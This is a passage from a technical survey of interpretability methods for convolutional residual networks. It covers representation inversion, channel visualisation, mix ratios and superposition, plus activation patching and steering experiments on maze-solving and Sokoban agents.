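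$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\|^2+\lambda R(x),$$

where $R$ penalises images that look unnatural. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead train a second network to produce the image from the activations. With squared error as the training objective, its best possible output is the average of all images that could have produced those activations:

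$$g(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[x\mid\Phi(x)=\phi\bigr].$$

If a layer responds identically to a red car and a blue one, the search may return a sharp image of either, possibly in the wrong colour, while the trained network will blend them into a purple car. Blur in the trained network's output therefore indicates details that the layer has lost or that the network did not learn to recover.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of a convolutional classifier keep almost photographic information about the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers of a network trained on ImageNet, and even from its predicted class probabilities. The small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong classes thus also vary with the image's colours and shapes.

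These reconstructions show that information is present in the activations, but not that the classifier uses it. The second network may also have inferred some of what appears in them. For example, if the activations indicate a lemon, the network can make it yellow whether or not the layer recorded the colour.

Both papers predate the residual network, so they studied plain networks. In related work on position in ResNets, Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare the state at one position in the network with each patch of the input image. In the last block of a ResNet, the state at a position resembled patches from a broad area of the image, while in earlier layers it matched its own location better. Vision transformers usually kept a clear match to the end, but lost much of it when trained to classify from an average over all positions, as ResNets do. The loss of position therefore seems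 to come at least partly from how the network is read out.

The training task may also affect what a layer keeps. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) notes that CKA studies find class information concentrated in the deeper layers of networks trained with labels. Networks trained without labels spread various attributes throughout their layers.

### A classifier that keeps everything

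If fine detail fades as the class becomes readable, perhaps a network has to discard detail to recognise objects. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a classifier that cannot discard information before its final readout.

The network splits its state into two parts, $a$ and $b$. Each block computes

$$(a,b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(b,\;a+F(b)\bigr).$$

Given the output $(u,v)$, the input is $b=u$ and $a=v-F(u)$. For example, let $F(b)=b^2$, $a=1$ and $b=3$. The output is $(3,10)$, and subtracting $3^2$ from 10 recovers $a=1$. This doesn't require inverting $F$, which would be impossible here without knowing the sign of $b$. Unlike the invertibility guarantee for ordinary residual blocks, this one needs no limit on the branch's Lipschitz constant, because $b$ passes through unchanged and can be used to recompute $F(b)$.

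Downsampling has to be reversible as well. i-RevNet moves each small square of neighbouring values into separate channels at one position, instead of skipping positions. The grid shrinks and the number of channels grows to match. *Mimic and Fool* (2019) gives the sizes for one version, which turns a 224×224×3 image into a 7×7×3072 state. The image and the state each contain 150,528 numbers, whereas ResNet-18 ends with 25,088.

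On ImageNet, i-RevNet matched the accuracy of ResNets with a similar number of layers, and Jacobsen and colleagues could recover the input exactly from its last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, Behrmann and colleagues found that an i-RevNet performed about as well as a 164-layer ResNet, with an error of 5.6%.

The accuracy of i-RevNet shows that a network can recognize images without discarding information in its convolutional layers. Its final readout still discards information, since a thousand class scores cannot identify every possible image. Ordinary ResNets may also lose a great deal of information in their convolutional layers, which this result does not test.

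i-RevNet classifies images without removing irrelevant information. Jacobsen and colleagues found that its layers progressively separate the classes and contract the differences within each class. The compression in the late layers of networks with a tunnel has a similar effect on distances, but i-RevNet never maps two images to the same representation. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information as a way to compare layers because, in an invertible network such as i-RevNet, it is the same for every pair of layers, however differently they arrange the images.

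Contraction can bring the features of different images very close together. *Mimic and Fool* describes an attack on i-RevNet that makes limited changes to a starting image so that its features imitate those of a photograph from another class. The paper reports a high success rate on 100 target photographs. In one case, the network classified two quite different-looking images as an ice bear. An exact inverse could still distinguish the two, but only from small differences in their features that did not affect the classifier's label.

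## Following single channels through a block

CKA and image reconstruction show little about what a block does to any one part of the stream. To find out, a researcher can compare what a single channel responds to in the block's input, in the update the block adds to the stream, and in the block's output.

### Finding what a channel responds to

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and keep the few that activate the channel most. These *top-activating images* show how the channel behaves on real data, but a photograph contains many things. If all the top images show dogs on grass, the channel may respond to the dogs, the grass or both.

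*Feature visualisation* produces a synthetic image instead. A researcher starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the channel's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. If $a_c(x)$ is the activation of channel $c$ for image $x$, the aim is to find

$$\hat X=\arg\max_x\,\bigl[a_c(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr],$$

where $R$ again penalises unnatural images. The activation can be the value at one position, usually the centre, or the average over the grid. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that without such constraints the result is mostly fine-grained noise. Another remedy is *jitter*, which means shifting the image slightly at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up.

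A synthetic image can isolate what makes a channel respond, but it may show only one aspect of the cause. For one channel of InceptionV1, the first Inception network, the image looked like the top of a dog's head. When researchers generated several images that differed from one another, they found that the channel responded mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it most strongly included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

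Photographs also help people predict a channel's activations better than synthetic images do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants chose which of two new images would activate a channel strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%.

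### The same channel at successive blocks

In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) collected the nine photographs that most strongly activated the same channels after successive blocks of a trained ResNet-50. Of four randomly chosen channels in stage 1, one hardly changed. Another went from responding to slightly curved dark lines to responding to loops and tighter curves. A third showed no recognisable pattern until the second block, where it began to respond to parallel lines.

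Changes in stage 4 looked more like refinement. After the first block, seven of one channel's nine top images showed men in suits, and after the third block all nine did. In a channel that Chu and colleagues picked by hand, the number of top images showing tandem bicycles rose from one to six to nine. They did not follow channels from one stage to the next, because channel numbers no longer correspond after the projection between stages.

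Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, compared ResNet-34 with the same network without shortcuts. They found that channels kept similar features across early layers of the ResNet, though they illustrate this with only a few examples. After the first max pooling, ResNet-34 had 13 silent channels, which stayed at zero for every validation image, and the plain network had two. Adding random noise to the silent channels raised the ResNet's loss by 1.27 but had almost no effect on the plain network.

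This is probably because the shortcuts carry the noise into channels that later blocks use. Kobayashi and Shouno suspect that ResNet-34 leaves some channels empty at first so that later blocks can write new features there. If so, a block can add a feature to the stream without refining or replacing an old one.

### The mix ratio

In his 2024 study of ResNet-18, Longon measured whether each channel keeps its old feature. For channel $c$ of a block, he made one synthetic image that maximises the input, $\hat X_I$, and another that maximises the write, $\hat X_B$. He then compared how strongly the two images activate the block's output $O_c$ at the centre of the grid:

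$$M_c=\frac{O_c(\hat X_I)}{O_c(\hat X_B)}.$$

This is the *mix ratio*. The output still responds mainly to the input's feature when the ratio is high, to both features when it is near 1, and mainly to the write's feature when it is low. Longon capped the ratio at 5 and also assigned 5 to channels with negative writes.

Three invented channels show how it works. Each sum is the input plus the write.

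| Channel | Output for the input's image | Output for the write's image | Mix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8 + 0 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Mixed | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 |
| Overwritten | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0.125 |

In the last row, the block erases most of the old feature, but a ratio of 0.125 can also occur without erasure. If the input's image gives 2 + 0 = 2 and the write's image gives 0 + 16 = 16, the ratio is 2/16 = 0.125 because the new feature is much stronger, while the old one passes through at full strength.

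### Kept, mixed and overwritten channels

Longon numbers blocks by stage and position, counting positions from zero, so block 2.1 is the second block of stage 2. He computed the mix ratio for every channel from block 1.1 to block 4.1. He left out block 1.0 because its input comes from max pooling, where the gradient is often zero and the optimisation stalls.

Overwriting dominates in blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, which begin new stages. The input there is the stream after the projection, so even a kept channel would hold a blend of old channels. Ogden's *Residual Streams* also reports that the write outweighs the shortcut at these boundaries. The ratios in blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 are more evenly spread. Block 4.1 also has an identity shortcut, but all 512 of its channels have a ratio below 0.25.

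In blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, channels with higher mix ratios have smaller weights in the branch's last convolution and in the batch normalisation after it. The network seems to keep a channel by writing little to it. This mechanism is plausible, but the smaller weights are weak independent evidence for it, because a small write tends to raise the mix ratio by definition.

The evidence that blocks actively erase old features is mixed. If they do, the write should be negative when the input's feature is present. Longon found many such negative writes, and in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 they were significantly lower in overwritten channels than in kept ones. But many kept channels had negative writes too. He then correlated each channel's input with its write across all the ImageNet validation photographs that activated the input. Overwritten channels had more negative correlations in block 3.1 but not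 in blocks 1.1 or 2.1. Overwriting may therefore depend more on large writes than on targeted erasure.

### Combining two sizes of the same feature

A mixed channel could be useful if its input and its write respond to the same pattern at different sizes. Their sum would then respond to both, making the output less sensitive to scale. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, searched for such channels with two criteria:

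$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(B_c(\hat X_I)\bigr)<B_c\bigl(S(\hat X_I)\bigr),\qquad \frac23<M_c<\frac32.$$

Here $B_c$ is the write, and $S$ crops the central half of the image in each direction and enlarges it to the original size. The first criterion requires the write to respond more when the input's preferred pattern is doubled in size. The second requires the output to respond about equally to the original and enlarged images.

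| Block | Channels that pass | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 9% |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 2.1 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.1 | 46 | 18% |

No channel passed in the other three blocks. Some of the patterns are easy to recognise. For example, cylinders at a particular angle are small in the input's image and large in the write's image.

The first criterion is loose because any increase counts, and it might also pass channels that have nothing to do with scale. In block 2.1, the centre value of the input depends on a patch at most 67 pixels wide, while the centre value of the write depends on a patch at most 99 pixels wide. Enlarging the input's image fills more of the write's patch with pattern, which could raise the response of any texture detector.

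To see whether the network uses these channels, Longon ablated them in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 by replacing each with its mean activation. As a control, he ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen channels that had failed the criteria, in ten trials per block. He then measured ImageNet accuracy on ordinary images and on images enlarged by cropping away 10% to 50% of their width and height.

The chosen channels might matter more for recognising objects of any size. For block 2.1, Longon therefore used only random sets that did more damage than the chosen channels on ordinary images as controls. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so there he also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than ablating the chosen channels did. At every level of enlargement, ablating the chosen channels did more damage relative to the controls than it did on ordinary images.

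However, the effect is small, and the screening may account for part of it. Random sets selected for doing unusual damage to ordinary images would tend to do closer to average damage to any altered images, which would make the damage from the chosen channels look larger by comparison. Repeating the test with a different alteration, such as blur, would show whether the extra damage is specific to scale.

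### The trouble with synthetic images

The mix ratio and the scale criteria both depend on images that no camera would produce. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images activate a network the same way photographs do. They made a synthetic image for each class of InceptionV1 and compared the activations it produced at every layer with those produced by photographs. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, synthetic images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class.

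The problem may be less severe for Longon's images, which pass through fewer layers because they were made for channels in the middle of ResNet-18. But Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Without strong assumptions about a network, the image that maximises a channel does not determine how the channel responds to other images, or even whether a new image will bring the activation closer to its maximum or its minimum.

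Longon made the images for the earliest blocks without jitter, because it made the activations unreliable, and used more jitter for later blocks, so differences between blocks may partly reflect this setting. The results also vary between runs. In block 2.0, at least four channels passed the 2024 study's three criteria for scale invariance, but only two passed in 2025, even though the newer study dropped one of the criteria.

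As a check, Longon repeated the 2024 scale test using each channel's nine top photographs instead of synthetic images. The 23 channels that passed both versions are the best candidates for scale invariance: one in block 1.1, four in block 2.0, and nine each in blocks 2.1 and 3.1.

### Why individual channels can be meaningful

Following a channel makes sense only if the network treats it as more than an arbitrary axis. In a network without nonlinearities, it would be arbitrary. One layer could rotate its output by any matrix $Q$, and the next could undo the rotation:

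$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x.$$

A ReLU prevents this because it acts on each channel separately. It turns the state $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, and a 45° rotation then gives about $(0.71,0.71)$. Rotating first gives about $(1.41,0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The two orders give different results, so a network cannot rotate its channels freely. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a ReLU only allows the channels to be renumbered and rescaled.

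*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term *privileged basis* for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. Both ResNet designs have one because they apply a ReLU to the stream's channels, either after each addition or at the start of each branch. A transformer has no comparable step, so the axes of its stream have no obvious significance.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) randomly rotated the layers of a small convolutional network, froze each rotated layer and retrained the ones after it. The later layers could not compensate for the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had never been trained.

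The axes matter within one network, but separate training runs need not produce the same ones. When Brown and colleagues paired the channels of separately trained ResNets as well as possible, the channels usually matched less well than those of untrained networks. However, *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) found that the responses of single units in deep layers recur across networks more than chance would predict. The residual stream may help determine the axes, because ConvNeXt networks that shared just two frozen early blocks had much more similar channels in later layers.

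Kurtosis offers another test of whether features line up with channels. It measures how prone a variable is to extreme values:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}[X]=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A channel that is quiet for most images and very active for a few has a higher one. In *Residual Streams*, Ogden found high kurtosis in the channels of ResNets and values of about 3 after rotating the axes at random.

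The post explains this by placing the ReLU just before the addition, which is wrong for the standard design. If the ReLU came there, writes could never be negative and no block could erase anything. The measurements still show that the channel axes are special, but high kurtosis does not show that a channel has a meaningful feature, because applying a ReLU to normally distributed random numbers also raises their kurtosis, from 3 to about 5.4. Rotation mixes many channels, which brings the value back towards 3. Ogden averaged each channel over the image, which would weaken this effect but might not eliminate it.

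### Several features in one channel

Even where the axes are special, one channel may respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows a channel of InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has channels by encoding each one as a combination of channels.

Suppose a network has two channels and three features, which it represents as $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.7,0.7)$. The first channel then responds to both the first and the third feature. A later unit can still detect the third by computing

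$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7h_1+0.7h_2-0.75),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two channels. This gives 0.23 for the third feature alone and 0 for either of the others alone. If the first two occur together, it gives 0.65, a false alarm. The arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a channel near the end of a ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The two classes activate it through different channels in the previous layer. Hesse and colleagues used this difference to split the channel into two, one for each class, without changing the network's output. Across all the shared channels they identified in that layer, the two new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own class, and −9% and −21% for the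 other.

Such channels make the mix ratio harder to interpret. A block might keep the clock feature and overwrite the cauliflower feature, but the ratio is a single number that depends on which feature the synthetic image shows.

*Sparse autoencoders* are a way to look for features that do not line up with channels. An autoencoder of this kind learns to approximate an activation vector $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

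where each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. It usually has more features than the layer has channels. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many features are active at once.

Gorton (2024) applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Researchers had already found a family of channels there that detect curves at different angles, but some angles were missing. The autoencoder found features for several of them. It also split a channel that responds to curves at two very different angles into two single-curve features and a leftover feature that still responds to both. The leftover feature shrank when Gorton penalised active features more heavily, which suggests that it was a flaw in the decomposition.

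InceptionV1 has no residual stream, and the work on ResNets covers only a few points in the network. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an autoencoder on the 512 averaged channels that ResNet-18 passes to its classifier, using the ten classes of Imagenette. Each class had one dominant feature, while weaker features were often shared. Weakening the classifier's weights on channels tied to the church feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and left other classes almost unaffected. Doing the same with a feature for towers reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which have other distinctive features. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more of the dominant features were shared.

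Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, asked whether superposition makes two networks look less alike than they are. If a channel in one network responds to a single feature and its best match in the other network mixes three equally, their correlation is at most $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, even if both networks represent the same features. Longon et al. trained autoencoders on two ResNet-50s with different starting weights. Matching the autoencoders' features instead of the networks' channels improved the match in the last block of stage 4 but worsened it in the last block of stage 2.

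Deeper features may be rarer and therefore more likely to share channels, but Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may also have constructed new features instead of recovering the network's own. Longon and colleagues took their activations from inside the blocks, after the 3×3 convolution, while Flovik took activations after the final block. Extending the mix ratio to superposed features would require following a sparse feature from a block's input to its output, which neither study does.

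### Overwriting or refinement in the last stage

The low mix ratios in block 4.1 seem to contradict iterative refinement, which predicts that late blocks improve existing features. They also seem to conflict with the tandem bicycle and men-in-suits examples from ResNet-50, and with Ogden's observation that a channel in that network became increasingly specific to goldfish over the last stage.

A low ratio is compatible with refinement, however. Suppose a channel's input and write both respond to goldfish, but the write is more selective and much stronger. On the input's preferred image, the input might contribute 4 and the write 2, for a total of 6. On the write's preferred image, they might contribute 3 and 37, for a total of 40. The ratio is 0.15, which counts as overwriting, although the channel has become a better goldfish detector. Longon found signs of this in block 4.1, where the input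 and write had similar preferred images in the three channels he displayed. But those were the channels with ratios closest to 1, so the other 509 may behave differently.

The evidence for refinement is ambiguous too. At least eight of the nine images that most strongly activated the tandem-bicycle channel changed between the first and last blocks of the stage. The last block's contribution to that channel responded to spokes, so the block improved the detector by adding a different but related feature. Whether this is refinement or partial overwriting depends on how similar two features must be to count as the same one.

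Block 4.1 writes strongly, but we can't tell from the mix ratio whether it replaces the old features or sharpens them. A direct test would be to rank ordinary photographs by each channel's activation at the block's input and again at its output. The top images at the input should still rank high at the output if the block sharpens old features, but the two rankings should have little in common if it replaces them.

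## Editing the stream and tracing its effect on the output

Researchers test whether a network's output depends on what a channel detects by changing part of the stream while the network processes an image, running the remaining layers as usual, and comparing the new output with the original.

### Three kinds of edit

Let $h(A)$ be the state at some depth when the network processes input $A$. In *activation replacement*, also called patching or resampling, a researcher runs a second input $B$ and copies part of its state into the run on $A$. For a chosen set of channels $S$, the edited state is

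$$h'_c=\begin{cases}h_c(B)&\text{if } c\in S,\\ h_c(A)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If copying these channels' values between the runs on images $A$ and $B$ changes the output, the later layers use some difference between the images that these channels carry. Using two photographs that differ only in lighting limits that difference to the effects of lighting, whereas with unrelated photographs it could be any of the many ways they differ. Each copied value comes from a real run, but the combination of copied and original values may not occur for any real image.

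In a *direct edit*, the researcher writes values chosen by hand into the stream to test a specific guess about what its values mean. If a high value at some position means that an object is there, writing a high value at an empty position should have the same effect as placing the object there. A success shows that the value can produce the behaviour, but not that the network normally produces it this way, especially if the value is larger than any that occurs naturally.

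The third method adds a *difference vector*, often called a steering vector. The researcher runs two inputs that differ in one respect, subtracts one state from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to later runs:

$$v=h(A^{+})-h(A^{-}),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

Editing the stream with $v = h(A^{+}) - h(A^{-})$ doesn't require guessing which channels matter, because $v$ covers all of them. For the same reason, a successful edit doesn't show which channels were responsible. Subtracting $v$ from $h(A^{+})$ gives exactly $h(A^{-})$, so only inputs other than these two can test whether the method works.

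### A network that looks for cheese

The best-known use of all three methods on a convolutional residual network began with an agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The paper trained agents to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right part of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

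*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these agents, trained on mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. At every step, its network receives a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions or staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps.

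The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutions in three stages. Each stage starts with a convolution and max pooling, followed by two residual blocks of two convolutions each. Within a stage, nothing alters the sum after an addition. No shortcut goes around the convolution at the start of a stage, so each stage starts a new stream. Mini and colleagues worked at the output of the first residual block in stage 2, after eight of the 15 convolutions. The state there has 128 channels of 16×16 positions, or 32,768 numbers.

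Mini and colleagues concentrated on mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A logistic regression on three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which should be irrelevant to an agent that has to follow the corridors. Leaving it out reduced the accuracy only to 81.7%, and they are cautious about its influence.

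### Replacing the cheese channels

Mini and colleagues inspected the channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 of the 128 that had high values at the cheese's position. They proposed that these channels affect the agent only by passing on where the cheese is. If so, copying their values from another maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, even if all the walls differ. Copying them from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there.

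Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap is good evidence that the channels pass on the cheese's position. The 11% means that either the channels also affect the agent in some other way or mixing activations from two mazes is itself disruptive.

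A second experiment measured the average change in action probabilities across every open square of 30 mazes, and included a control with 11 randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese in the second maze made little difference for the control channels. It mattered more for the cheese channels, but about 70% of the change occurred even when the position matched. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than their proposal predicts. They may have picked channels that have more influence in general, and an average over the whole maze can hide large changes at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

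### Moving the agent with one number

Channel 55, one of the eleven, normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese. Mini and colleagues set one activation in this channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although only one of the 32,768 activations had changed.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. For a target $t$ steps away, they computed

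$$P=\Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of making the correct move $a_i$ at square $s_i$ on the shortest path. This is a typical probability per step, so it allows a fair comparison between near and distant targets. In 13×13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. The difference compounds over a path. If every step had exactly these probabilities, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second.

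Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The edits were least successful for squares far from the route to the upper right corner, though at every distance they made the agent more likely to reach the square. When Mini and colleagues copied the cheese channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent usually went to the upper right instead.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" describes the eleven channels as representing a goal. The results fit a more modest description equally well, that the channels record where the cheese is and later layers determine how much its location matters compared with the top-right corner. Editing the channels can then redirect the agent only where the later layers give the cheese enough weight.

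### Subtracting and adding the cheese

Mini and colleagues also computed a *cheese vector* by running the same maze with and without cheese, with the agent at its starting square, and taking the difference between the two states. They subtracted this vector at every step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of heading for the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding a random vector with entries of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector did more than disrupt the network.

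Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. If it represented a general drive towards cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more often. Mini and colleagues think that subtracting it mostly hides the cheese at one location. Consistent with this, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze. After the subtraction, the agent behaved just as it did with no cheese present in some mazes, but not in others.

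A second vector showed the reverse pattern. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that its open squares extended further into the upper right corner, and subtracted the original maze's state from the altered one's. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

Both asymmetries would follow if the later layers responded to a signal only within a limited range, for example by treating values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Cheese already in the maze gives a signal of 1, so subtracting 1 removes the response and adding 1 changes nothing. The extended corner is absent from the ordinary maze, so its signal is 0 and only adding 1 has an effect. The study does not isolate such a mechanism, but the possibility is a reason to both add and subtract a steering vector before concluding that the network ignores a feature.

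### Other routes and the choice of layer

Moving the cheese worked better than editing the eleven channels, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms. Any such mechanism must affect the output through the 128 channels of the state they edited, because no shortcut bypasses it. Copying all 128 channels from a run with the cheese moved would therefore exactly reproduce the effect of moving it.

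So the missing information is either in the other 117 channels or in parts of the eleven that the edits left alone. The second possibility is realistic because cheese in the middle of the image can influence a 10×10 patch of positions in every channel at this depth, and the edits changed only one position per channel. To distinguish the two, a researcher could run the network on the same maze with the cheese moved, then copy every value of the eleven channels from that run into the original run. Any remaining shortfall would come from the other 117 channels.

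This kind of edit is also easier at the halfway point because the state is still a grid that lines up with the maze, so a researcher can choose a number that corresponds to a place. After the last stage, the network flattens its grid into one long list, and a linear layer mixes the positions. An edit there could still change the next move, but specifying a destination would be much harder. The results at this one layer do not show where the network first computes the cheese's position.

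### Planned moves in Sokoban networks

Later studies found channels with a similar role in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. Most of this work is on the DRC, a recurrent convolutional network with three layers of 32 channels that runs three times before each move. Unlike a ResNet, the DRC carries memory from one move to the next, but its channels are also grids that line up with the board.

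Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. They then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added these vectors at selected squares to make the agent take the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

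| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked about 30% of the time in most cases, but results varied greatly from one random probe to the next, so a success rate means little without this control. The edits to box routes also worked better in later layers, although the probes could read the planned moves about equally well in all three layers. How well a probe reads a layer is evidently a poor guide to how strongly an edit there will affect behaviour.

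Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet agent too. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a ResNet's plan became more readable across its early and middle layers. Unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's plan did not improve when the agent had extra time before moving, because the ResNet has no memory and starts again from the board at every step.

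In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a DRC by hand instead of using probes. They labelled 59 of them *path channels*. A high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. To test the labels, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

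They then edited channels directly to make the agent take a different next move.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Probe vector for box movements | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Probe vector for agent movements | 20.7% |
| Two groups of channels for the next move only | 98.9% and 99.7% |

Channels clearly outperform probes for agent movements, but for box movements their advantage is within the margin of error. The channels for agent movements score lower than those for box movements partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The near-perfect scores in the last row are the least surprising, since these channels hold little more than the move the network is about to output.

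Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels in four other DRCs that they trained independently. Because they knew what the channels represent, they could also interpret the filters connecting those channels, many of which extend a planned path by one square. When they multiplied these filters by 1.4, an agent trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. These results strengthen the case that convolutional networks can store positions and plans in editable channels, but they are not a replication of the maze experiments on another ResNet.

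### Direct and total effects

All these edits measure a *total effect*, the change in the output after every later layer has processed the edit. Because the stream is a running sum, we can also measure a block's *direct effect*, the contribution its output makes through the shortcuts alone. In the last stage of a pre-activation network, ignoring the final normalisation and ReLU, the direct effect of block $l$ on a class's score $y$ is $w^{\top}F_l(x_l)$, where $w$ is the classifier's weights for that class.

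Now remove the write and run the later blocks again. If $x_i'$ are the new states and $y'$ is the new score, the total effect is

$$y-y'=w^{\top}F_l(x_l)+\sum_{i>l}w^{\top}\bigl[F_i(x_i)-F_i(x_i')\bigr].$$

A block's *indirect effect* is the sum of the changes it causes in later blocks' writes. It can cancel much of the direct effect. Suppose the score is the value of a single channel that starts at 1. Block 1 adds 3, and block 2 subtracts whatever exceeds 2, so the channel goes from 1 to 4 to 2. Without block 1, it stays at 1. Block 1 therefore has a direct effect of 3, an indirect effect of −2 and a total effect of 1. A block that writes only to channels the classifier doesn't read has no direct effect, but it can still change the score if a later block reads those channels.

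In the maze network, the edited layer has no direct effect in this sense, because every route from stage 2 to the output passes through the convolution at the start of stage 3. In a standard ResNet, a researcher can define a direct effect only by holding the ReLU masks fixed from the original run, but an actual edit may change those masks.

### Integrated gradients

Measuring total effects one channel at a time requires a new run for every channel. A cheaper estimate multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which takes a single backward pass. As in Srinivas and Fleuret's example, this fails when the output has levelled off. Take two channels, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that both signal the same object, and let the output be

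$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2).$$

When both channels are 1, the output is 1 but both gradients are zero, so the estimate gives neither channel any credit.

*Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input $x'$, such as a blank image, to the real input $x$. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply it to hidden layers. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ changes from the baseline to the photograph, and the contribution of hidden unit $j$ is

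$$C_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, let both channels rise together from 0 to 1. The gradients are 1 until the channels reach 0.5 and zero after that, so each channel contributes 0.5. The contributions add up to 1, the full change in the output. This property is called *completeness*, and it follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the terms for all the units add up to $dy/d\alpha$, so

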